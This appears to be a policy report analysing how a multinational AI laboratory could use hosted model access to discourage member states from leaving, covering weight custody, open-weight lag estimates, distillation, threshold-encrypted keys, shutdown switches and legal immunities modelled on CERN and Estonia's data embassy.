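A state that left would therefore keep the published models, which are the least dangerous, but would depend on the laboratory for the most dangerous ones. The laboratory could still withdraw those, which it has the most reason to do. Petropoulos and colleagues do not draw this useful consequence.

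The middle stage is more complicated because the weights go to companies. A government would then get the model through a licensed firm's API and would not deal directly with the laboratory for that service. If the firm's home country left, the weights would be on servers within that country's jurisdiction, and the laboratory would have little control over them beyond its contract with the firm. This arrangement could be common, since Petropoulos and colleagues, in their chapter on funding, prefer licensing to serving models directly and expect the laboratory to offer its own products only in rare cases.

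Membership comes in tiers as well. Full members would vote, have access to the models in the higher security tier, and pay substantially more. Partial members would join only less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Partial members would therefore get a hosted service. Full members would get more than that, but the plan does not specify whether they would receive copies of the weights. If they did, the states that know most about the laboratory would also be the ones whose departure would harm it most.

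The laboratory could discipline members that break the rules by suspending their voting rights, restricting their access to sensitive technology or, for serious breaches such as unauthorised technology transfer, expelling them. Petropoulos and colleagues think existing international institutions often lack such powers. The laboratory could restrict access to a hosted model immediately, but doing so for a licensed model would come too late.

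The proposal's membership rules cover expulsion but not voluntary withdrawal. Its funding chapter does mention withdrawal, and recommends long-term commitments like those at CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose members pay for at least seven years and are then in theory free to leave. A fixed term like this would give a joint AI laboratory a predictable income, but it would not determine which models a state could still run if it left after seven years.

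### Open release

A laboratory could also publish its weights, so that anyone could hold them. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025), named after the aircraft maker that European countries set up together to compete with Boeing, leans in this direction. In it, Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose an international, public-private laboratory built on "open infrastructure" for regions and countries such as Europe, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They argue that developers of open models face rising training costs and uneven access to computing power, that work on the most general models is becoming opaque again, and that a multilateral laboratory could show that AI can be a public good.

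The announcement does not state who would hold the weights. Open infrastructure could mean shared data centres, a public API or models that anyone can download, so the proposal is not a firm commitment to open release.

Petropoulos and colleagues start with open release because small firms and start-ups could then build on models they could never afford to train. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) add in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that open models have no access fee and that local developers can adapt them more freely. They cite the Indian government, which has made building local applications on open models a core part of its IndiaAI initiative. Open release would also appeal to member states because nobody can cut them off from a model they have already downloaded.

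But a state that never joined can download the same model on the same day. If a laboratory published everything, its members would be paying for other things, such as a say in what to train next, contracts for their companies or a few months of use before release. Those may be worth a lot to a country with a strong AI industry, but a country that mainly wants a good model for its public services would find it cheaper to stay out and wait. No one in this group argues for publishing models regardless of danger. Petropoulos and colleagues abandon open release once a model could do grave harm, for instance in cyberattacks or synthetic biology, and Dennis and colleagues count among the risks that a published model cannot be recalled.

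### What else a laboratory could share

A laboratory can offer more than use of its model. Dennis and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, distinguish between sharing the resources for developing AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing the financial proceeds. They mostly discuss what leading AI countries and companies might share with poorer countries, but the distinction applies equally well to a joint laboratory. The last column of this table extends the distinction to exit from the laboratory.

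| What is shared | Examples | What the provider can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Chips, cloud computing, data, training for staff, knowledge of methods | Cloud computing at once; chips only by refusing new deliveries; data and knowledge already shared, not at all |
| Access | Applications, APIs, open-weight models | Applications and APIs at once; weights already delivered, not at all |
| Proceeds | Cash payments, shares in AI companies | Future payments, depending on the legal terms |

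Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, but it is also the easiest benefit to replace, since a departing state can find other income more easily than another frontier model. Access to a model is worth less where networks are poor. Dennis and colleagues note that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and the government of a poorly connected country would lose little if an API stopped working.

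Chips lie between these cases. Haydn Belfield (2025), in a paper subtitled *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies carry out the largest training runs together. A key incentive to join is the supply of advanced chips, which states need to train models and run them at scale. A state that left the partnership would keep the chips it had. But AI chips last four years on average, according to Petropoulos and colleagues, so the loss of new deliveries would begin to hurt within a few years and would eventually affect the state's ability to run any copy of the weights it had at home.

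Forethought's plan is unusual in that a state that left peacefully could still buy API access but would lose the right to buy frontier chips. It could use the project's models but would find it increasingly hard to train its own. This makes sense for a project that aims to prevent rivals.

Dennis and colleagues suggest that countries might accept common safety standards if their share of AI's benefits depended on it. They compare this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers. A state that expects a reliable share also has less reason to gamble on a race it may lose. They caution that sharing the technology itself could instead encourage racing, by bringing a lagging state close enough to the leaders to think it could win. Hosted access probably carries less of this risk than sharing weights or training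 methods, because it leaves the recipient less able to build a competing model.

Dennis and colleagues also point out that leading AI states could go back on their commitments. A country that had planned around the promised benefits could then be more vulnerable than before, so they think such arrangements will probably need ways to hold the provider to its commitments.

### Access that a state forfeits by leaving

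The four plans with something to offer on access compare as follows.

| Plan | Who holds the weights | Who may use the model | Terms | On exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, "Intelsat for AGI" | Founders hold encrypted parts, if feasible | Members, and non-members in good standing | Paid API access to selected models; limits on training elsewhere | No withdrawal clause; a compliant leaver would presumably keep API access |
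| Abecassis and colleagues | Left to the founders; the memo assumes licensing | Members and their companies | "Guaranteed, cheap" access, perhaps scaled to contributions | No provision |
| Petropoulos and colleagues, "CERN for AI" | Everyone, then licensed firms, then only the laboratory, as danger rises | Depends on the model and the tier of membership | Licence fees or paid use; restrictions for misconduct | Rules on expulsion, none on what a voluntary leaver loses |
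| Public AI, "Airbus for AI" | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | "Open infrastructure" | Not stated in the announcement |

None of these plans expressly offers hosted access as a benefit that a state forfeits by leaving. Forethought makes API access conditional on a state's conduct. Petropoulos and colleagues would restrict a member's access as a punishment, but a state that gives notice and withdraws may have done nothing wrong. Dennis and colleagues argue generally for conditional benefits but don't apply the argument to a state leaving a laboratory. The idea is therefore a fairly small step from existing proposals, but negotiators would have no clause to copy.

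The omission probably has something to do with the purpose of these texts, which is to persuade governments to join. Listing what a state would lose by leaving would make that harder. The texts also focus on other dangers. Forethought worries most about one country seizing control, and Abecassis and colleagues about dependence on foreign companies.

Anyone who wrote such a clause would have to decide what access non-members get. If every country that keeps to the limits on training can buy the same API access as a member, a state that leaves loses no access, whatever the treaty provides. The laboratory could give members an advantage by offering non-members an older model, a higher price or a lower limit on use. A larger advantage gives members more reason to stay, but it also leaves non-members with less to lose by breaking the limits on training and more reason to build their own model.

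## What a leaving member loses and what it keeps

A state that loses hosted access keeps whatever it made with the model's earlier answers, and it can look for another model. An exit clause that ends access therefore takes away only part of the benefit of membership. The clause discourages leaving more when that part is large and the replacement model is worse.

### How much of a benefit ends with access

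A benefit's recallability is the share of its value that ends when the provider ends access. Suppose a ministry would have drawn value V from a benefit over the next year as a member, and draws value K from it over the same year after a cutoff. Then

recallability = (V − K) / V.

A service that answers citizens' tax questions has a recallability close to 1, because the model has to answer each new question. A law that the model has translated into a minority language has a recallability close to 0, because the ministry keeps the translation. Software can have a high or low recallability. A program the model wrote to assign hospital beds by fixed rules keeps working after the cutoff, but a program that consults the model about every patient stops immediately.

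| What the member got from the model | After a cutoff | What reduces its value later |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh answers | End | – |
| Software that calls the model | Stops until someone connects it to another model | – |
| Reports, translations and analyses | Remain | They go out of date |
| Software that runs without the model | Keeps working | It needs maintenance |
| Repaired security flaws | Stay repaired | New flaws appear |
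| Staff skill | Mostly remains | Some of it applies only to the old model |
| A model trained on the outputs | Keeps working | Newer models overtake it |

An adapter that the member trained on the hosted model stops with it, since it works with no other.

The security repairs a state made as a member are very valuable when it leaves, but become less so each month. According to *Open-weight models*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, its researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to turn security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. A state that repaired all its known flaws as a member would still need a capable model after leaving to keep up with attackers who use one.

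Recallability also depends on what the state does before it leaves. Treaties commonly require notice, and a government that has given a year's notice can use that year to get lasting work from the model, such as checking old code, writing software that runs without the model and drafting training material for staff. A long notice period gives the other members time to adjust, but it also reduces what the departing state loses by leaving.

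### Models trained on the outputs

A member can also save the model's answers and use them to train its own model, which it can keep using after it loses access to the laboratory's. This practice is called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that in 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion word fragments from Claude. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its accusation does not establish how much the outputs helped them.

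Distillation can work with much less data than that. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion word fragments are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. If 100,000 officials each received 4,000 word fragments of answers a day, a government would collect 4 billion in ten working days and 100 billion in about a working year. The officials' everyday letters and summaries would make a much poorer training set than answers chosen for the purpose. Even so, a usage limit low enough to rule out distillation would probably also restrict ordinary work.

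The next table shows what such training passes on, using Epoch AI's figures for DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on its outputs. AIME and MATH are sets of math problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | Weights used at each step | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
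| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest of the four models came within about ten percentage points of R1 on every test. The smallest scored less than half as high as R1 on two of the tests, though even it did well on MATH. A state that wanted a model for one narrow task could therefore get most of what it needed from a small one, but it could not expect a small model to keep the joint model's full range of abilities.

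Based on evidence it calls patchy, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broad abilities near the frontier with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that depend on recalling many facts. Strong reasoning across many settings usually also requires large-scale training by trial and error, which a developer has to run itself. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that distillation from American models explains at most a small part of the abilities of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. If so, a departing member with saved answers but few engineers would not get nearly as far as Moonshot.

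A treaty can forbid members to train on the outputs, but after a member leaves, the ban is as hard to enforce as a duty to delete the weights. It may be harder, because a model trained on them has different weights from the laboratory's, so an inspector who found the file might not recognise it.

### How far open-weight models trail

Most members that leave would not need to train their own model, because they could download an open-weight one. How much they lose therefore depends on how far the best open-weight model is behind the joint model.

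Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it. Epoch AI later used data from 1 September 2026 to put the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the leading model by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open-weight model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations with resampled test results. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher central score, the average lag rose to six months.

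They also measured an average gap of 8 points. At 15 points a year, a four-month lag should produce a gap of 5 points and a six-month lag one of 7.5, so the stricter six-month figure fits the measured gap better. Both lag estimates may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers cannot prepare for, and that companies do not always release their best closed models.

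The lag has varied a lot. Epoch AI put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, in a 2024 report that Özcan and colleagues cite, but later put the average for January 2023 to October 2025 at three months. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, it scored 157.3 on the index, against 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the leading model in Epoch AI's data. By central scores, K3 was still slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released in early March, so its lag was a little over four months.

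Open-weight models seem to be further behind in cyber operations, where a laboratory may have the strongest reason to keep its model from a state that has left:

- The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer exercises. This is a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models.
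- CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the greatest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.
- In October 2026 Epoch AI put the lag of GLM-5.3, the next version, at six to seven months.

### What hosting adds to the cost of leaving

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more a state loses by leaving if it never had the weights. The calculation is this report's own and takes only the rate of improvement and the lag from Epoch AI.

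Suppose the joint model improves by g points a year and the best open-weight model trails it by L years. Assume for now that the joint model is the best in the world. A state leaves at time zero and always uses the best model it can get.

1. Without the weights, the state uses the best open-weight model. It is gL points behind the members at every moment.
2. With the old weights, the state starts level with the members. The old model does not improve, so after t years the state is gt points behind.
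3. After L years, open-weight models reach the level of the old weights. The state switches to them and is gL points behind from then on.

The weights therefore give the state an advantage of gL points on the first day, which shrinks steadily to zero over L years. The total is the area of a triangle with height gL and base L:

extra loss under hosting = ½ × L × gL = gL²/2.

The unit is the point-year, which means being one point behind for one year. With g = 15 and L = 4/12, a leaver without weights loses 15 × 4/12 = 5.0 point-years in the first year. Hosting accounts for 15 × (4/12)² / 2 ≈ 0.8 of this, so a leaver with the old weights loses about 4.2. The result changes quickly with the lag:

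| Lag of open-weight models | First-year loss without weights | First-year loss with old weights | Added by hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 7 months | 8.8 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 months | 15.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Using 14 points a year instead of 15 lowers every figure by about 7%.

With a lag of four months, hosting accounts for only a sixth of the first-year loss. The rest comes from losing access to new models, which ends at exit under either arrangement. Hosting's share shrinks over a longer period, because hosting adds to the loss only once, while the lack of new models adds to it every year. After five years, the leaving state has lost 25 point-years without the weights and about 24.2 with them.

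The part of a leaver's loss that hosting adds grows with the square of open-weight models' lag, so hosting matters far more when the lag is long. Tripling the lag from four months to a year triples the leaver's total first-year loss but multiplies the part that hosting adds by nine.

The safety benefit of hosting is also temporary. If a state leaves with the weights and removes the safeguards, then for L years it has an unguarded model better than any the public can download. After that, anyone can obtain one as good. Hosting prevents this head start, which could matter a lot in cyber operations even if it lasts only half a year.

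### When the assumptions fail

If the joint laboratory's model is B years behind the best in the world, it is only L − B years ahead of open-weight models, and L − B replaces L in the calculation. If open-weight models are four months behind the frontier and the laboratory is two months behind, a leaving member loses 2.5 point-years in the first year, about 0.2 of which comes from hosting. If the laboratory is four months behind, the leaving member loses nothing. If it is six months behind, the leaving member gets a better model, and the remaining members should be using that model too.

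This is a real danger for a laboratory without American participation. A chart by Abecassis and colleagues shows that in October 2025 the United States had AI computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 processors, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They argue that their partnership could still reach the frontier by pooling resources and betting on approaches that need less scale, and they expect five European "Gigafactories" to have more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Epoch AI is more doubtful. It thinks good researchers, copied innovations and distillation probably cannot fully make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, although it does not rule out a breakthrough.

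According to Interconnects, Moonshot competes with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources, and its K3 is clearly the strongest open model so far. A joint laboratory in a similar position might do as well. That would be impressive, but the laboratory would still have almost nothing to withhold from a member that left, because anyone can download Moonshot's model. A laboratory led by the United States, like Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", is more likely to have a lead that a member would lose access to by leaving.

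A state that leaves might also buy hosted access from a company and get a better model than any it could download. If companies sold models as good as the laboratory's, leaving would cause no loss of capability. But the state would lose its vote and depend on a foreign supplier. Abecassis and colleagues regard that dependence as a serious weakness because the supplier can restrict or degrade the service. In a crisis, that weakness could matter more than a few index points. The laboratory would again have more to withhold if companies kept their best models to themselves.

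Giving the leaver the ability to improve the old weights makes them last longer. If its engineers add h points a year, with h smaller than g, open-weight models need gL/(g − h) years to catch up, and the advantage of having the weights grows to

g²L² / (2(g − h)).

With h = 5 and a four-month lag, the old model stays ahead for six months instead of four, and the advantage rises from 0.8 to about 1.3 point-years. But engineers who can improve the old model can probably also improve a downloaded one, so the true advantage should be between those two values.

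Distillation, or training a model on the joint model's outputs, gives a hosted member part of what the weights would have given it. This weakens hosting, but only a little if the copy is mediocre. Suppose that on the day of exit the copy closes half the gap between open-weight models and the joint model. Open-weight models then overtake it after half the lag. The copy's advantage starts half as large as that of the weights and lasts half as long, so the state recovers a quarter of the loss, or about 0.2 of the 0.8 point-years.

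The estimates so far assume that developers keep publishing strong models. If they all stopped on the day the state left, the state would lose 7.5 point-years in the first year if it had the old weights and 12.5 if it didn't. Hosting would therefore add 5.0 point-years to the loss in that year, six times as much as in the earlier estimate, and another 5.0 each year after.

Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press for such a stop once open-weight models become dangerous enough, just as governments restricted the spread of nuclear technology and cryptography. Companies have also changed their minds about open releases, in both directions. In April 2026 Epoch AI described Alibaba as leaning towards closed releases and Meta as wavering, while Baidu had earlier given up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Moonshot then released K3, which Axios' *AI race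 splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts with an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, ten weeks earlier that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3's results on general tests suggest that a treaty should not count on a lead staying the same size, though they do not refute an estimate about cyber capabilities.

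The strongest open-weight models in 2026 come from Chinese companies, so a joint laboratory's hold over its members depends partly on what those companies and the Chinese government decide. Some governments might refuse to run a Chinese model in a ministry even on their own servers. They would have fewer models to choose from and probably a longer lag, so the one-year case may fit them better than the average does.

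The calculation also treats every index point as equally valuable, which is wrong for many uses. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models are fast and capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. An office that sorts forms might not notice a loss of five points, but that loss could decide whether a cyber defence agency finds a flaw before opponents who have the better model.

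Models with similar index scores can also differ greatly in how useful they are in practice. DeepSeek-R1 scored within about three points of the leading model when it came out in January 2025, yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration. They think GLM-5.3 and K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success.

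The index leaves out the disruption of leaving. A state with the weights already has servers and staff to run them, so its services continue through the exit. A state that relied on hosting has to buy or rent machines, install another model, reconnect its software and test the results. If its tax office has no working model for a month, it loses the whole benefit for that month, not just a few points of quality. For an unprepared state, this loss could easily exceed the 0.8 point-years in the calculation. A state that has kept a second model ready would avoid most of it.

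### Britain and Galileo's restricted signal

Britain's departure from the European Union is a test of whether the prospect of losing a hosted benefit keeps a state from leaving. Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, broadcasts an open signal that any compatible phone can use. It also broadcasts an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, for government-authorised users such as armed forces and emergency services. Receivers need keys to use the encrypted signal, so the EU can end a country's access without altering the satellites.

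British voters chose to leave the EU in June 2016. Access to Galileo's restricted signal became a prominent dispute only in 2018, when the EU made clear that Britain would lose its place in the secure parts of the programme. The British government objected because its companies had helped build the system, and it studied a national alternative. By the end of 2018 it had given up on using Galileo for defence, and in 2020 it dropped its plan for a similar constellation of its own. Britain left the EU in January 2020 and its transition period ended that December, but British phones still receive Galileo's open signal.

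The prospect of losing Galileo's restricted signal did not stop Britain from leaving the EU, but this is weak evidence about a joint AI laboratory. Britain was deciding on EU membership as a whole, of which satellite navigation was a tiny part, and the loss became a public issue only after the vote. Britain also had a good alternative and little to lose, because its armed forces could keep using the American GPS, including its encrypted military signal, and the restricted Galileo service was not yet in full operation.

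Access to the model would be a main reason for joining a joint laboratory, so a member would weigh losing it more heavily than Britain weighed losing Galileo's signal. But a government can only take that loss into account if it knows about it before deciding whether to leave. A laboratory that wants hosted access to discourage exit should therefore state in its founding treaty what a leaver will lose, instead of settling this after a state gives notice.

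## Who should hold the weights and the power to switch access off

Someone has to carry out an exit clause, and whoever can cut off a departing member can usually do more than that. A custodian who fully controls the weights and the servers can copy the model for its own use, stop the service for everyone, or cancel a single member's credentials. A safeguard against one of these actions often doesn't prevent the others. For example, encryption may keep a custodian from copying the weights, but the custodian can still switch off the servers.

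The leading member state, an international organisation with legal immunity, or a neutral country could hold the weights, or the members could hold them jointly, each with part of a key.

| Custodian | Who could seize the weights | Who could stop the service | Whose courts and export laws apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading member | Its government, at any time | Its government, by an order to the operator | Its own |
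| International organisation with immunity | The host state, by breaking its agreement or invoking a security exception | The organisation, the host state, and suppliers of chips and power | Arbitration for most disputes; export law of the states that supplied the technology |
| Neutral country | Its government, unless it has granted immunity | Its government, and foreign suppliers | Its own, plus the export law of the supplying states |
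| Members jointly, through shared keys | In storage, any group large enough to decrypt; in use, the state with the data centre | The state with the data centre, and any group large enough to withhold the key | Those of every state with a data centre, plus the supplying states' export law |

### The leading member

The leading member is probably best able to protect the weights. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects that companies may need help from their own state's intelligence and security agencies to protect weights against other states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. An international secretariat would struggle to catch up with a country that already has large agencies of this kind.

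If the leading member holds the weights, they would already be on its territory and subject to its courts and export laws, so its government would not have to seize them. An exit clause also works badly against the member that holds the weights. If a laboratory's only servers are in the United States, Canada would lose the model by leaving, but the United States could leave and keep the weights and the machines, and the members that stayed would lose the model.

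Voting rules in the laboratory's council would only partly restrain the leading member. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to decide anything that needs a simple majority. Enforcing the project's agreements requires two-thirds, so expelling or punishing a member probably would too, but a temporary suspension that the operator describes as a security measure might not.

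### Six key holders out of nine

MacAskill proposes to address this danger with threshold encryption, in which a set number of key holders, here six of the nine founders, must act together to decrypt the weights. A method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979 makes this feasible for stored weights.

The laboratory encrypts the file of weights, which may take up a terabyte, with a key of only 32 bytes. It deletes the readable file and divides the key. The simplest case has three holders, any two of whom can recover the key. Let the key be 7 and pick a random slope, say 3:

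f(x) = 7 + 3x

The three holders receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off its value at x = 0, which is the key. A single holder has one point, and lines through one point can reach any value at zero. (Real systems calculate with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that one part reveals nothing at all about the key.)

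For six holders out of nine, the laboratory replaces the line with a curve that has five random coefficients:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each of the nine founders gets one point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. In general, if t of n holders must agree to decrypt the weights, any n − t + 1 can prevent it, so any four founders can block decryption here.

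A threshold of six out of nine fits MacAskill's list of founders rather well, whether or not he chose them for this reason. Five of the nine form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so they would need at least one other founder to decrypt the weights. The four chip-making countries can block decryption if they stay together. If the threshold were five, the Five Eyes countries could decrypt the weights by themselves.

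Each founder would hold one part of the decryption key, regardless of its share of the votes. With 52% of the votes, the United States can block any major decision, such as releasing the weights. But six other founders could combine their parts of the key and decrypt the weights without the United States, in breach of the project's rules. The United States may well ask that decryption always require its part. That is easy to arrange mathematically, and it would give the United States a veto over decryption as well.

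A founder that leaves keeps its part of the key. The remaining eight can then draw a new curve for the same key, hand out new parts and delete their old ones. The leaver's part does not fit the new curve, so it is useless unless five other founders secretly kept their old parts.

### The data centre where the model runs

Threshold encryption protects the weights only while they are in storage. A server needs the decrypted weights to answer requests, so six founders must agree to decrypt them, which leaves a usable copy in the memory of machines on some state's territory. A government that sends soldiers into the building can stop the service or keep it running for itself alone, without anyone's part of the key. On ordinary servers it can also copy the weights out of memory, and even confidential computing is weakest against an attacker who has physical control of the machines.

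Some methods avoid bringing the whole model together in one place. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes splitting a model so each party holds a different subset of its weights, and using cryptography to compute on weights that stay encrypted or divided among the parties. Computing on fully encrypted weights is still far too slow for a large service.

Splitting the model needs no encryption but runs into the speed of light. Suppose each of the nine founders ran some of the model's layers in its capital. Every word fragment of an answer would have to pass through all nine capitals in turn before work on the next could start. Even in straight lines, the round trip is about 40,000 kilometres, and light in a glass fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres per second:

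40,000 km ÷ 200,000 km/s = 0.2 seconds per word fragment

A 500-fragment answer would take at least 100 seconds, and 10,000 fragments of reasoning would take more than half an hour. The nine data centres could process many answers at once, so they would not sit idle, but few ministries would accept the wait. Splitting the model this way also requires all nine parties to take part all the time, so any one of them could stop it.

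MacAskill instead proposes spreading the data centres across the founding countries. If copies of the model ran at several sites and the United States seized the half of the computing power on its soil, the other founders could keep a reduced service running for themselves. But every site with a running copy gives another government the chance to take the weights and gives foreign spies another target. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends the opposite for the related problem of monitoring how people use a model. It would keep the weights in a few physical locations whose security other parties can check.

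### A shutdown switch for every founder

The kill switches in Forethought's plan would let another founder turn off the machines after such a seizure. The draft treaty attached to the plan divides the computing power but doesn't mention the switches or the parts of the key, so a founder that signed it as it stands would have no right to either.

If each switch works alone, any founder can stop the service for all. Suppose each of the nine has a 1% chance per year of doing this wrongly, because of a quarrel or a mistake or because someone has hacked the switch, and suppose these chances are independent. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is

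1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 8.6%.

If two founders have to act together, the figure drops to about 0.3%. The true value would be higher, since a quarrel could easily set several founders against the rest. But requiring two founders seems to have little downside, because a real takeover would alarm all eight of the others.

A worse defect of a switch that works by sending a signal is that whoever controls the building can disconnect the cable, just as they could to block a stop order to a sealed copy. The servers would instead have to stop unless the founders keep approving their operation. A founder would then use its switch by withholding approval. The number of founders needed to decrypt the weights would also determine how many must withhold approval to stop the service.

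| Approvals needed to keep running | Founders who can stop the service together | Other founders a host state needs on its side |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |

If the service needs six founders' approval to run, it would continue even if three founders went offline or backed out, while a host state that seized the machines would still need five other founders to approve. Requiring eight approvals protects better against a takeover by several allies but makes an accidental shutdown more likely. Both thresholds assume that the protected hardware can withstand the host's attempts to break into it, which is a large assumption if the host is a determined great power.

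These switches stop the service for everyone. Anyone who can edit the list of credentials can cut off a single member by removing its credentials, and neither the divided key nor the switches prevent that. The members could set the servers to accept a removal only if, say, six founders had signed it. The operator could still slow down or drop a member's requests, so the members would also need to monitor the quality of service.

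### Immune premises: CERN and the data embassy

A custodian that is not a state must keep its machines on a state's territory. International organisations protect themselves with a headquarters agreement, a treaty with the host state that sets out their legal position there. The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), which covers CERN in Geneva, makes CERN's premises, archives and documents inviolable. Swiss officials may enter the premises only with the consent of the director-general or an authorised representative. CERN's property is also immune from search, requisition, confiscation and any other interference by a public authority.

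For a laboratory with data centres in several countries, CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004) is a better model because it binds every state that joins it. It covers documents "in whatever form", wherever they are and whoever holds them, which would probably include a file of weights. It protects CERN's property from interference by legislative as well as executive action. It also bars anyone from restricting the circulation of information material that CERN sends or receives in its official work.

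Both texts contain the same gap. The Swiss Federal Council kept the right to take all useful precautions for Switzerland's security, and the protocol reserves a similar right for each state party. A state that uses this right should contact CERN as soon as circumstances allow. The clause is reasonable for a physics laboratory, but if governments regard a laboratory's product as a matter of national security, it could permit nearly everything the other articles forbid. The preamble to CERN's *Tripartite agreement* with France and Switzerland on radiation protection and safety refers specifically to this clause, and a country that hosted a powerful AI model might reasonably want a comparable say in its safety.

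Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg shows how much protection a host can give a foreign government's servers. According to Euronews (2019), it is a room of servers that store what Estonia needs to keep its government and core public services running if somebody destroys the main servers at home. The agreement between the two countries, included in the bill to approve it (Chambre des Députés, *Projet de loi*, 2017), bars Luxembourg's officials from the premises without Estonia's approval, except in a fire or another emergency that calls for immediate protective measures. Estonia's equipment is immune from every form of legal process, and its data count as state archives. Luxembourg must protect the premises to the same standard as its own. Unlike CERN's agreements, this one contains no general exception for the host's security.

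International and EU law govern Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's law supplements them where applicable. The explanatory statement to the bill adds that the centre is not an embassy in the legal sense and that the agreement gives no one immunity, so an Estonian technician who leaves the server room is under Luxembourg's ordinary law. These terms are more modest than an Estonian official suggested when telling Euronews that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". Laura Kask explains in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data* that Estonia insisted on a written agreement because it did not want to find out in court whether the Vienna Convention, the treaty that protects embassies, covers servers.

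The two hosts can also end their agreements. Luxembourg must give 24 months' notice, and Switzerland must give two years' notice after talks on a revision have failed. Either period is ample time to move the file of weights and perhaps enough to move a data centre. After termination, Luxembourg may hand Estonia's data only to Estonia's authorised representative. A joint laboratory would have to decide in advance who represents it if its members split into two camps that both ask for the weights. A divided key is a workable answer, because the host can release the encrypted file to either camp and only a camp with six founders will be able to open it.

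### What a neutral host cannot settle

Luxembourg belongs to NATO, so it is not neutral. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* reports that Estonia chose it as a trusted ally with highly secure, state-owned data centres. Monaco followed in 2021 with its own "e-embassy" in Luxembourg, an arrangement that the Government of Luxembourg's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* describes as hosting in a friendly country. These precedents show that a host can bind itself to leave servers alone, but not that neutrality adds anything.

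A neutral host might help if the members distrust one another more than they distrust an outsider. It has less reason to favour one camp, and it would not be a party to a war between members. But it is also a small state that larger states can pressure, and the machines in its territory depend on several of those larger states.

A backup store needs little electricity and can run for years on the same hardware, but a data centre that serves an advanced model to many governments needs a large supply of power, new chips every few years and engineers to maintain them. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in an endnote that, in practice, having enough computing power for frontier AI means having American-produced processors. Even if a neutral country refuses to let foreign police into the building, it has no way to make a foreign company deliver spare parts.

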